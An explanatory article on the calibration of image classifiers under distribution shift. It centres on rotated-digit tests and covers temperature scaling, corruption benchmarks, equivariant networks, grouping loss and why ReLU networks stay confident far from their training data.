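# Calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift: how confidence and accuracy separate when images are rotated, and how to measure the gap

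## Confidence, calibration and shifted data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that output a probability, or confidence, along with the class. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the predictions it makes at 90% are correct. A hospital that sends only the low-confidence scans to a physician relies on this match. A classifier can be calibrated on images like those in its training set but not on images from another scanner, or on blurred or rotated copies of the same images.

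### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class, the logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Taking exponentials makes every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the terms add up to one. Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox outputs the logits (4, 2, 1) for one photograph. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.844, where confidence means the probability of the predicted class.

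The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Scaling up the differences moves the confidence towards 1. The probabilities sum to 1 for any input, even a picture of something other than a cat, dog or fox, so with K classes the confidence is always at least 1/K.

Accuracy is the share of images in a set that the classifier labels correctly. The confidence gap is the classifier's mean confidence on that set minus its accuracy. A network with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of +0.15 and is overconfident. A network with a negative gap is underconfident.

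The softmax formula does not ensure that predictions made with a confidence of 0.844 are right 84.4% of the time, though training encourages this. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that, given unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated model minimizes the usual training losses. Real training sets are finite and networks overfit them, so this guarantee does not hold in practice.

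### What calibration means exactly

The standard definition compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence separately. A classifier is calibrated if

P(prediction correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A classifier can have a confidence gap of zero and still be miscalibrated. Suppose it makes half its predictions with 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes the other half with 0.6 confidence and gets 70% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but it is overconfident by 0.1 on the first half and underconfident by 0.1 on the second.

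This property has no settled name. Minderer and colleagues call it "top-label calibration", as does *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call it "confidence calibration" and keep "top-label" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted class. Other definitions also cover the probabilities of the classes the network did not choose. The strictest covers the whole list of probabilities at once, and Gupta and Ramdas note that it is infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes. Most experiments on images therefore use the version above, which concerns only the top class.

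The P in the definition is a probability over a population of images and their true labels. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the population, so a claim that a network is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the images. An example from Gupta and Ramdas illustrates this, though they built it to argue for their stricter condition. Patients come in two equally common types, a and b. A classifier names a disease for each patient, always with confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of type a and all of type b. Overall, it is right 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on this population.

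If the same classifier is used in a clinic where nine in ten patients are of type a, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 28%, but its stated confidence is still 60%. In a clinic where nine in ten are of type b, its accuracy is 92%, and it is badly underconfident. The model and its accuracy on each type of patient are the same in both clinics.

Real networks have some of this structure too. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 nearly matched the accuracy. But within that group, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8, so the close overall match depended on the mix of predicted classes.

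### Reading a reliability diagram

A finite test set contains few or no images with a confidence of exactly 0.844, so the definition cannot be checked at each confidence value. Researchers usually group the predictions into bins instead, for example ten bins of width 0.1. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie along the diagonal. A bin with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70 falls well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence.

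The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, and the numbers can be very uneven. In Gupta and Ramdas's CIFAR-10 test, nearly 92% of predictions fell into the top bin, from 0.9 to 1. A large deviation at 0.4 may therefore involve only a few images, while a small one at 0.95 involves almost all of them. Careful authors print a histogram of confidence next to the diagram. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common single-number summary, weights each bin's distance from the diagonal by the number of images in the bin.

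### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

The modern literature on calibration starts with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). They compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The ResNet was more accurate but much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 16.5% against LeNet's 4.9%, and its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the other networks they tried, on photographs and text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

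Guo and colleagues then varied the design and the training one factor at a time. Calibration errors were larger in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals between layers), and in networks with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have shown causes, but they offered a plausible mechanism. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, the test error kept improving in this phase, from 29% to 27%, while the quality of the probabilities on test images got worse. Newer models differ from the networks they tested, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found several recent ones underconfident on ordinary test images.

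The same paper made temperature scaling the standard remedy. One takes the trained network as it is, divides all its logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, and applies softmax to the result:

p = softmax(z / T)

For the photograph with the logits (4, 2, 1), a temperature of 2 has this effect:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
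| Dog | 2 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the prediction is still "cat" and accuracy stays the same. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, towards 1/K as the temperature grows, and temperatures below 1 raise it towards 1, so the method can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence.

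Choosing T requires labelled images that were not used in training. T is set to minimise the negative log-likelihood on these images, which is the sum of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. Because T is a single parameter, fitting it takes a fraction of a second. The fitted T cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 161-layer DenseNet on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, from 6.3% to 2.0%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers in place of T, overfitted the held-out images and left the CIFAR-100 ResNet with an ECE of 25.5%, worse than with no correction.

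These results are striking for a single parameter, but they depend on the training, held-out and test images all coming from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state. T corrects the average overconfidence on the held-out images. If the gap between confidence and accuracy differs in size or sign on another population, there is no reason to expect the same T to correct it.

### In-distribution, shifted and out-of-distribution images

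Suppose someone trains a cat-versus-dog classifier on a collection of sharp photographs. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, such as a cat photograph picked at random from that collection and held out for testing. Shifted data come from a changed source but still belong to the known classes, such as a cat photographed through a blurry lens. Out-of-distribution data belong to none of the known classes. Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the example of an airplane shown to a cat-versus-dog classifier.

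A blurry photo of a cat still has a correct label in a cat-or-dog classifier, so one can compute accuracy, a confidence gap and a reliability diagram for a thousand blurry cats and dogs. On photos of airplanes, every answer is wrong, and softmax confidence cannot fall below 0.5 because there are only two classes. One can check at most whether confidence is lower than usual. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the source of this example, keeps the two tests separate for this reason. It tests networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on rotated digits and measures accuracy and the quality of the probabilities. It also tests the same networks on Not-MNIST, which contains no digits, but examines only their predictions there.

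Many authors use these terms more loosely. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies "out-of-distribution" to any difference between training and test data, and Minderer and colleagues use it for blurred and pixelated photographs of classes that were in the training data. Readers comparing papers have to check which kind of data the term refers to in each one.

Statisticians have a narrower term, covariate shift. It means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and label does not:

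P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The two clinics above are another example, since only the proportions of patients differ between them. They also show that covariate shift alone can destroy calibration, in either direction.

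For altered images, the second half of the definition is partly a convention, because people who blur a photograph of a cat keep the label "cat" even when little of the cat is visible. Shifts outside the laboratory often break the condition outright. For example, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied chest X-rays from two sources that differed in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence at the same time.

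### The corruption benchmarks

To study shift systematically, researchers need images that become harder to classify in known steps while their labels stay the same. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C for this purpose. It alters the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, from four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each alteration has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the set. Some alterations are partly random, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. The images are meant only for testing, because a network trained on them would already be familiar with the alterations. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

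Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to compare error rates. Ovadia and colleagues used it to study calibration, by tracking confidence and accuracy together as severity rises, and much later work has followed them. The same severity level is not always comparable across corruptions, because each corruption has its own scale. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a brightness change at the same level does. Papers also differ in how many corruptions they include. The original benchmark has 15 types, plus one extra for each group, while Ovadia and colleagues used 16 and Hekler and colleagues used 19, so averages for "ImageNet-C at severity 5" do not always cover the same images.

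A more serious worry is that synthetic corruptions may not represent how images change with a new hospital or camera. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to realistic shifts, and they criticize most studies of calibration under shift for using only synthetic ones. Synthetic datasets do give researchers more control, because each image appears with the same label at five known strengths of corruption.

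Rotation is not among the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich included it in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which tests whether the predicted class changes as an image turns slightly from one frame to the next. Ovadia and colleagues made test images with large rotations and known labels by turning the MNIST digits further and further from upright.

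## Image rotation as a test of calibration

A rotation test turns a set of labelled images by increasing angles and checks whether a classifier's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. The rotated images take only a few lines of code to produce. The angle is an irregular measure of the shift's severity, because in images of digits a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9 but leaves a 0 looking much the same.

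### Building the test

An experimenter trains a network on upright images and then makes one copy of the test set for each angle, such as 0°, 10° and 20°. Every copy keeps the original labels, so a 4 turned by 30° is still labeled 4. The network classifies each copy, and the experimenter plots accuracy and mean confidence against the angle. The vertical distance between the two curves is the confidence gap. A reliability diagram at a few angles helps catch calibration errors that cancel in the mean.

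Ovadia and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with LeNet and repeated it ten times. They write that a network would ideally grow less certain as its accuracy fell, so that it stayed as well calibrated on rotated digits as on upright ones. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method they tried, so the accuracy curves hardly distinguished the methods. The Brier score, which depends on the predicted probabilities, showed clear differences. The methods also ranked differently on MNIST than on the other datasets they tested, so success on rotated digits is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

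Two well-known experiments each used a single handwritten 1, rotated through a range of angles. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, plotted how a network's outputs varied when they switched off random parts of the network. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, showed an ordinary network giving wrong answers with high softmax probability. Both experiments illustrate confident error well, but they cannot measure calibration, because at each angle the network is either right or wrong about one digit.

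### Accuracy at each angle

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, published accuracies in steps of 10° for a fairly ordinary network. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and fitted only a new final layer to upright MNIST digits. These are their averages over three runs:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Change from previous angle (points) |
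|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.5% | |
| 10° | 97.3% | −1.2 |
| 20° | 94.7% | −2.6 |
| 30° | 89.2% | −5.5 |
| 40° | 80.3% | −8.9 |
| 50° | 68.1% | −12.2 |
| 60° | 55.0% | −13.1 |
| 70° | 44.5% | −10.5 |
| 80° | 38.6% | −5.9 |
| 90° | 36.5% | −2.1 |
| 100° | 34.3% | −2.2 |

Accuracy falls by less than four points over the first 20° of rotation. Most of the loss comes between 30° and 70°, after which the curve flattens well above the 10% or so expected from random guessing. All the rotated sets contain the same 10,000 digits, so differences in handwriting cannot explain the differences between angles. The accuracy for upright images comes from other digits, held out from the training images, so the small first drop is a little less exact than the later ones.

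The largest accuracy losses in the same paper came from adding noise to digits, not rotating them, with some networks losing up to half their accuracy from one severity level to the next. The frozen ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 39.8% at the mildest of ten noise levels, but under rotation it didn't fall that low until about 80°. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is very rare in the photographs used for pretraining, while rotated objects are more common.

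They measured only accuracy, which does not determine even the sign of the confidence gap. With ten classes, mean confidence can lie anywhere between 0.10 and 1, so at 60°, where accuracy is 55.0%, the gap could be anything from −0.45 to +0.45. For the gap to be zero at every angle, the network's mean confidence would have to fall from 0.985 on upright digits to 0.343 at 100°.

### Angle range, interpolation and corners

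A single accuracy figure for "rotated MNIST" means little unless the range of angles is given. The network in the table averages 94.9% accuracy over 0° to 30° but 67.0% over 0° to 100°. Papers use different ranges, and Li and colleagues point out that the rotated MNIST in DomainBed, an older benchmark, covers a smaller range of angles than theirs.

The range of angles tested can also change which of two networks looks better. Li and colleagues compared two vision transformers, a newer type of network than the ResNet, with the same design but different pretraining. One was pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Both again received a new final layer fitted to upright digits. CLIP was slightly more accurate on upright digits, with 98.8% against 98.3%, and the two were level at 10°. At 20° CLIP was a point behind,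 and at 50° it had 58.0% against 68.4%. A test that stopped at 10° would not have shown this difference. The same could happen with confidence gaps, which is a reason to measure calibration at many angles over a wide range too.

The pixels of a rotated image do not line up with the original grid, so software has to interpolate, estimating each new pixel from its old neighbours. Taking the nearest old pixel leaves jagged edges, and averaging the four nearest blurs thin strokes. Ovadia and colleagues used spline interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the surrounding pixels and keeps edges sharper. The strokes of a 28 by 28 pixel digit are only a few pixels wide, so a rotation test partly measures the effect of blur. Rotations by multiples of 90° avoid this blur because every old pixel lands exactly on a new one, so sharper images are one possible reason for a kink in a curve at 90°.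 Rotating upright digits by some angle and back again gives an estimate of the effect. Any accuracy lost comes from interpolation, though the round trip applies it twice and so overstates the damage.

Rotating a square image inside a square frame cuts off the image's corners and leaves the frame's corners empty. At 45°, about 17% of the frame is empty. This causes little trouble in MNIST, because black filling matches the black background and the digits are small enough to stay almost entirely inside the frame. In a photograph, black filling leaves four dark triangles that ordinary pictures don't have.

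A network may respond to these triangles instead of to the tilted object. If its confidence drops, the experimenter might attribute the drop to the unfamiliar orientation when only the dark corners caused it. The triangles also change size with the angle, so a network trained on rotated photographs could learn to estimate the angle from them.

Cropping removes the triangles but changes the picture in another way. The largest upright square that fits inside a unit square turned by an angle θ between 0° and 90° has the side

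s = 1 / (cos θ + sin θ)

When a square image is rotated by 45°, the largest upright square crop that fits inside it has sides 0.71 times the original length and keeps only half of the area. Resizing this crop to the original dimensions makes objects appear 1.4 times as large as at 0°. Accuracy might then fall because of the zoom or because the crop cut off part of the object. The fairest test uses the 45° crop, or a circular mask, at every angle including 0°, so that only the orientation changes, although it then covers a smaller part of each photograph.

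### Digits that turn into other digits

A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. The rotated image keeps the label 6, so a network that predicts 9 with 0.98 confidence counts as confidently wrong, although most people would also read the image as a 9.

This goes against the covariate-shift assumption, which requires the relation between image and label to stay the same. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, explain what the assumption buys. They split the probability that a classifier is wrong about a given image x into two parts:

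risk(x) = lowest possible risk(x) + excess risk(x)

The first part is the risk of the best possible rule, which is above zero only where the image is ambiguous. The second part comes from the difference between that rule and the one the network learned. Under covariate shift the best rule stays the best, and its error rate rises only if ambiguous images become more common. The learned rule can still be arbitrarily bad in regions with few or no training images.

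A 4 turned by 40° fits this account well enough. Hardly any training image looks like it, so nothing in the training data contradicts the label 4, and a network that gets it wrong has not learned about tilted digits. The upside-down 6 does look like many training images, but they are labeled 9. The best rule for upright digits therefore misclassifies it, and no amount of extra upright data would help.

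Digits that look like other digits when rotated can add a lot to the measured gap. About a fifth of the MNIST digits are 6s or 9s. If a network is perfectly calibrated on the other digits at 180° but classifies every 6 as a 9 and every 9 as a 6, with a confidence of 0.98, its overall gap is about 0.2 × 0.98, or nearly +0.20. Lowering its confidence on everything that looks like a 9 would make it underconfident on upright 9s. No single confidence value is right for both test sets, because the same picture is labelled 9 in one and 6 in the other.

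Between 90° and 180°, a rotated 6 gradually becomes a 9, and there is no natural angle at which the old label stops being right. Researchers can easily work around this by stopping at about 90°, leaving out the 6s and 9s, or reporting each digit separately. Li and colleagues rotated images up to 80° in some experiments and 100° in others, which avoids the worst of the problem.

Other digits, such as 8 and a plain 1, look almost the same after half a turn. So does a 0, which changes little at any angle if it is round. A 1 should therefore be hardest to read near 90°, where it lies flat, and easy again near 180°. About three in ten MNIST digits are a 0, 1 or 8, enough to raise average accuracy near 180°. The CLIP transformer may show the start of this recovery, since its accuracy rose from 32.1% at 90° to 33.3% at 100°, but the change is small and the frozen ResNet-50 was still losing accuracy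 at those angles. A larger angle does not always make the test harder, and on a full circle the average mixes digits that become readable again with digits whose labels have become wrong.

### Training on rotated images

Rotation is a distribution shift only for a network trained on upright images. If the training set contains digits at all angles up to 40°, a test digit turned by 30° is in-distribution. This can happen by accident, because many training recipes randomly distort the images. Li and colleagues used such distortions when they trained a transformer on digits from scratch, but switched off rotation and shearing for the rotation test.

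They also added rotated digits on purpose. Each row of this table shows the frozen ResNet-50 with a final layer fitted to a different range of angles, in steps of 10°:

| Angles in training | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° | 80° | 100° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 98.5% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 55.0% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| 0° to 20° | 98.2% | 98.3% | 93.8% | 77.1% | 58.6% | 48.6% |
| 0° to 40° | 97.2% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 77.6% | 61.3% |

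Accuracy stays near 98% within the training range and starts to decline at a larger angle. The network trained on the widest range is still 92.9% accurate at 60°, an angle absent from its training data. Accuracy on upright digits drops by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues divided the same 60,000 images among the training angles, so more data cannot explain the improvement.

Training on only the extremes works much less well. In another experiment, networks were trained from scratch on upright and strongly rotated digits, with nothing in between. When the added angle was large, these networks did not become reliable at the smaller angles, and at the mildest rotations they could do worse than networks trained only on upright digits. But networks trained on clean and very noisy digits coped well with the noise levels in between. Apparently, a digit at 40° does not combine the features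 of digits at 0° and 80° in a way the networks could use.

These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how much the extra angles reduce the confidence gap. Even inside the training range, a network calibrated on the whole mixture of angles can be miscalibrated at a single angle, as with the two types of patient. Anyone who cares about a particular angle therefore has to check calibration at that angle. If the training angles cover the full circle, 6s and 9s become ambiguous, and a calibrated network should divide its probability between the two labels.

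### Networks with built-in rotation symmetry

Instead of showing a network many rotated examples, designers can build the symmetry into its structure. A function f is invariant if its output does not change when the input turns:

f(turned x) = f(x), for every image x and every turn in a chosen set

Equivariance is more general than invariance. An equivariant network's output may change when the image is rotated, but only in a way that corresponds to the rotation. For example, if the network marks an object's position, the mark moves with the object. Classifiers need invariance, because an object's name does not depend on its angle.

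An exactly invariant classifier gives the same probabilities at every angle, so its confidence and accuracy curves are both flat. If it is overconfident by 0.05 on upright images, it is also overconfident by 0.05 at 30° and 90°. Built-in symmetry keeps the gap from growing with the angle but doesn't reduce it. Real networks with this symmetry only come close to exact invariance. On a square pixel grid, exact symmetry is possible for quarter turns, but at other angles interpolation and the handling of corners still change the input.

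Whether the symmetry is a good idea depends on the data. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases, taken from earlier work on accuracy. The symmetry is correct for an image if the rotated image occurs in the data with the matching label, incorrect if it occurs with a different label, and extrinsic if it never occurs. For upright digits, a half turn is correct for an 8, incorrect for a 6 and extrinsic for a 4.

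In the incorrect case, training cannot reduce the error below a certain limit. An invariant network must give the same answer for an image and all its rotated versions, so at best it chooses their most common label and gets the rest wrong. The limit is the sum of these errors over all such groups of images. For example, a simplified digit set might contain 10% 6s and 10% 9s, with every 6 an exact upside-down copy of a 9. A network invariant to 180° rotation cannot tell them apart, so it gets at least 10% of the upright digits wrong. Handwritten 9s differ slightly from rotated 6s, so the limit for MNIST would be lower.

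Berman and colleagues extend this reasoning from accuracy to calibration by grouping images that receive the same confidence. If the symmetry forces the network to misclassify a share k of a group, its accuracy there is at most 1 − k, and any confidence above 1 − k is too high. In the simplified set, k is 0.5 for the 6s and 9s. A network that classifies them with a confidence of 0.98 is overconfident on them by at least 0.48, which adds about 0.10 to its overall ECE. A network that gives them a confidence of 0.5 makes just as many errors but is perfectly calibrated on them. The wrong symmetry, which always lowers accuracy in such a case, therefore harms calibration only if the confidence stays too high.

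In experiments on real and simulated data, Berman and colleagues found that calibration tended to suffer when a network's built-in symmetry did not match the data. They cite only two earlier studies that directly examined the link between equivariance and calibration. Both were purely experimental, and one suggests that equivariance can improve calibration. The two findings are compatible because the effect depends on whether the symmetry matches the data. Rotational symmetry matches galaxy images, for example, because a galaxy's type does not depend on how the telescope was turned, and equivariant networks do well on these images with little training data. The theory of Berman and colleagues assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so it does not cover test images that are blurred or come from a new camera.

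## Why confidence does not fall as fast as accuracy

The example of the two clinics showed by arithmetic that a change in the mix of cases can be enough to open a confidence gap. The rest of the explanation concerns how networks respond to images unlike their training data. Researchers have proved a few results about this, but other explanations are still conjecture.

### The mix of images at one confidence

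Let r(x) be the chance that the network's prediction for image x is correct, or one minus the risk(x) of the previous section. The argument then runs in four steps:

1. The network's weights are fixed, so an image always receives the same prediction and the same confidence, whatever else is in the test set.
2. Under covariate shift, the relation between image and label is fixed too, so r(x) stays the same.
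3. The accuracy at confidence c is the average of r(x) over all the images that receive confidence c.
4. A covariate shift changes how common each image is, so it can change the mix of images that receive confidence c.

It follows that the accuracy at confidence c can change although no image has changed its confidence or its r(x). As a formula, step 3 is

accuracy at c = E[ r(x) | confidence = c ]

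where E stands for the average over the current collection of images.

Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.956 to two types of photograph. Sharp ones have r = 0.98 and blurred ones have r = 0.50. In the original collection, 95% of the photographs at this confidence are sharp, but a cheaper camera produces mostly blurred ones:

| Collection | Sharp (r = 0.98) | Blurred (r = 0.50) | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
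|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0 |
| Shifted | 20% | 80% | 0.596 | 0.956 | +0.36 |

Before the shift, 5% of the photographs are blurred. The network classifies these with 50% accuracy and the rest with 98% accuracy, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.956. This equals its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated at this level. After the shift, 80% of the photographs are blurred and accuracy falls to 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.596, but confidence stays at 0.956. The network was just as unreliable on blurred photographs before the shift, but there were too few of them to lower the average much.

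If every photograph has one certain label, r(x) can only be 1 or 0, because the prediction is either right or wrong. The values 0.98 and 0.50 are then averages over each type of photograph. The arithmetic still works as long as the shift changes only the proportions of the two types and not the photographs within each type.

Step 2 fails for the upside-down 6, where r(x) itself changes, so a gap can appear even if the mix stays the same.

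### When calibration carries over

The network in the example would have stayed calibrated if it had given sharp photographs a confidence of 0.98 and blurred ones 0.50. Its mean confidence would then have fallen with its accuracy, from 0.956 to 0.596. If r(x) is the same for all images that share a confidence, changing the mix of images cannot affect the accuracy at that confidence. This condition is strict, and where labels are certain it can hold at best for types of image rather than for individual images.

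A calibrated classifier also stays calibrated if the mix of images at each confidence level stays the same, even if the number of images at each level changes. For example, the shifted dataset may contain many more images at 0.6 and fewer at 0.9.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove a condition that covers both cases. Under covariate shift, the accuracy at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the average of r(x) at that confidence stays the same. This follows almost directly from step 3, and it means that accuracy at a given confidence can stay the same even if the new images don't resemble the old ones overall. Earlier recalibration methods tried to achieve that overall resemblance by reweighting the old images. Dong and colleagues turned their weaker condition into a training loss.

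They also give an example with a single number x as the input. The old inputs centre on −0.5 and the new ones on 0.5. The network gives class 1 the probability 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. At both x = 1 and x = −1, the network outputs 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes x = 1 more common and x = −1 less common, but the average true probability across these inputs remains 0.5. The network is overconfident by 0.25 at the 0.75 confidence level before and after the shift, so a miscalibrated network can keep its calibration errors too. Other shifts can still change its overall ECE by moving more predictions to confidence levels with large errors.

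Real shifts can violate the condition badly. Dong and colleagues trained a LeNet on two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The network's ECE was 61.9%, and ordinary temperature scaling only reduced it to 61.3%. ECE depends heavily on the shift, however. A 20-layer ResNet trained on MNIST and SVHN had an ECE of 9.1% on USPS.

How vulnerable a network is depends on how much r(x) varies among images with the same confidence. The resulting loss is called grouping loss. With squared error, it is the variance of r(x) within each confidence level, averaged over the levels. In the camera example, the variance rises from 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.48² ≈ 0.011 before the shift to 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.48² ≈ 0.037 after it.

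Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, showed how to estimate part of this loss even though r(x) can't be observed for a single image. They sorted images into confidence bins and used a decision tree to split each bin into regions, based on the inputs to the network's last layer. They then compared the regions' accuracy on images not used to choose the split. The result is a lower bound because it misses variation within a region.

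They applied this to 15 networks trained on ImageNet and found little or no grouping loss on ImageNet validation images. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Results on ImageNet-C were similar. Recalibrating the networks on the new images did not help, because recalibration adjusts the confidence of a whole group of images together. After recalibration, one network, a ConvNeXt, was well calibrated on ImageNet-R overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the other.

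The result on ordinary images is less reassuring than it looks. A type of image that makes up 5% of a group contributes little to the variance, and a type that does not occur contributes nothing. If a network is trained and tested on upright digits, the data may contain nothing like a 4 rotated by 60°. Calibration on the upright digits then does not constrain r(x) for the rotated ones.

### Confidence far from the training data

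The mix argument takes each image's confidence as given, so it does not explain why a network would give a blurred photograph a confidence of 0.956. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence is almost unavoidable for one extreme kind of unfamiliar input.

The theorem applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Many common image networks, including ordinary ResNets, are built this way. As long as no unit switches between passing on its signal and replacing it with zero, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each.

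Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α, which traces a straight ray from the origin through x and beyond. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there for good. From that point on, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α · s_k + a_k

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from the others, and softmax turns the growing difference into a confidence that approaches 1.

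When the three logits are 4α, 2α and α, the confidence is 0.844 at α = 1, 0.980 at α = 2 and 0.997 at α = 3. Temperature scaling only delays this rise, because dividing the logits by 2 means α must be twice as large to reach the same confidence.

The theorem holds only if the largest slope is unique. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which they consider a very mild condition, and even then the result holds only for almost every x. It also depends on the network's design. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the signals separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Vision transformers normally use it, so their confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 along a ray, though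 a bounded logit can still be large enough for a confidence of 0.99. Batch normalization does not prevent arbitrarily high confidence, because it keeps the logits bounded only on the training data.

Softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, the functions approach zero, the logits become nearly equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

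### From the theorem to rotated digits

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They still tested it by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. A typical noise image needed a factor of 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, about 99% or more of the images still received over 95% confidence. High confidence on meaningless input thus occurs within the valid range, even though the theorem does not guarantee it.

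The theorem does not explain why a network would be overconfident on a 4 rotated by 60°. It concerns an image moving outwards along a ray, so that its pixel norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, grows without limit. Rotating a digit moves its pixels around and changes their values only slightly, through interpolation, so the norm stays almost the same. Because pixel values are never negative, the rotated digit also cannot be further from the original than √2, or about 1.4, times that norm.

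Another experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that the two problems are separate in practice. Their MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.991 on test digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.463 on noise, although neither the letters nor the noise belonged to any of its classes. They then trained a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on noise images. Its mean confidence fell to 0.100 on noise, the lowest possible value, but only to 0.787 on letters. A rotated digit looks much more like a letter than like noise, so training on noise probably would not lower confidence on rotated digits much, though they did not test rotation.

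### Feature collapse

A classifier's last layer uses only features, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Feature collapse occurs when an unfamiliar image gets the same features as a familiar one. The classifier then gives the unfamiliar image the same high confidence as the familiar one.

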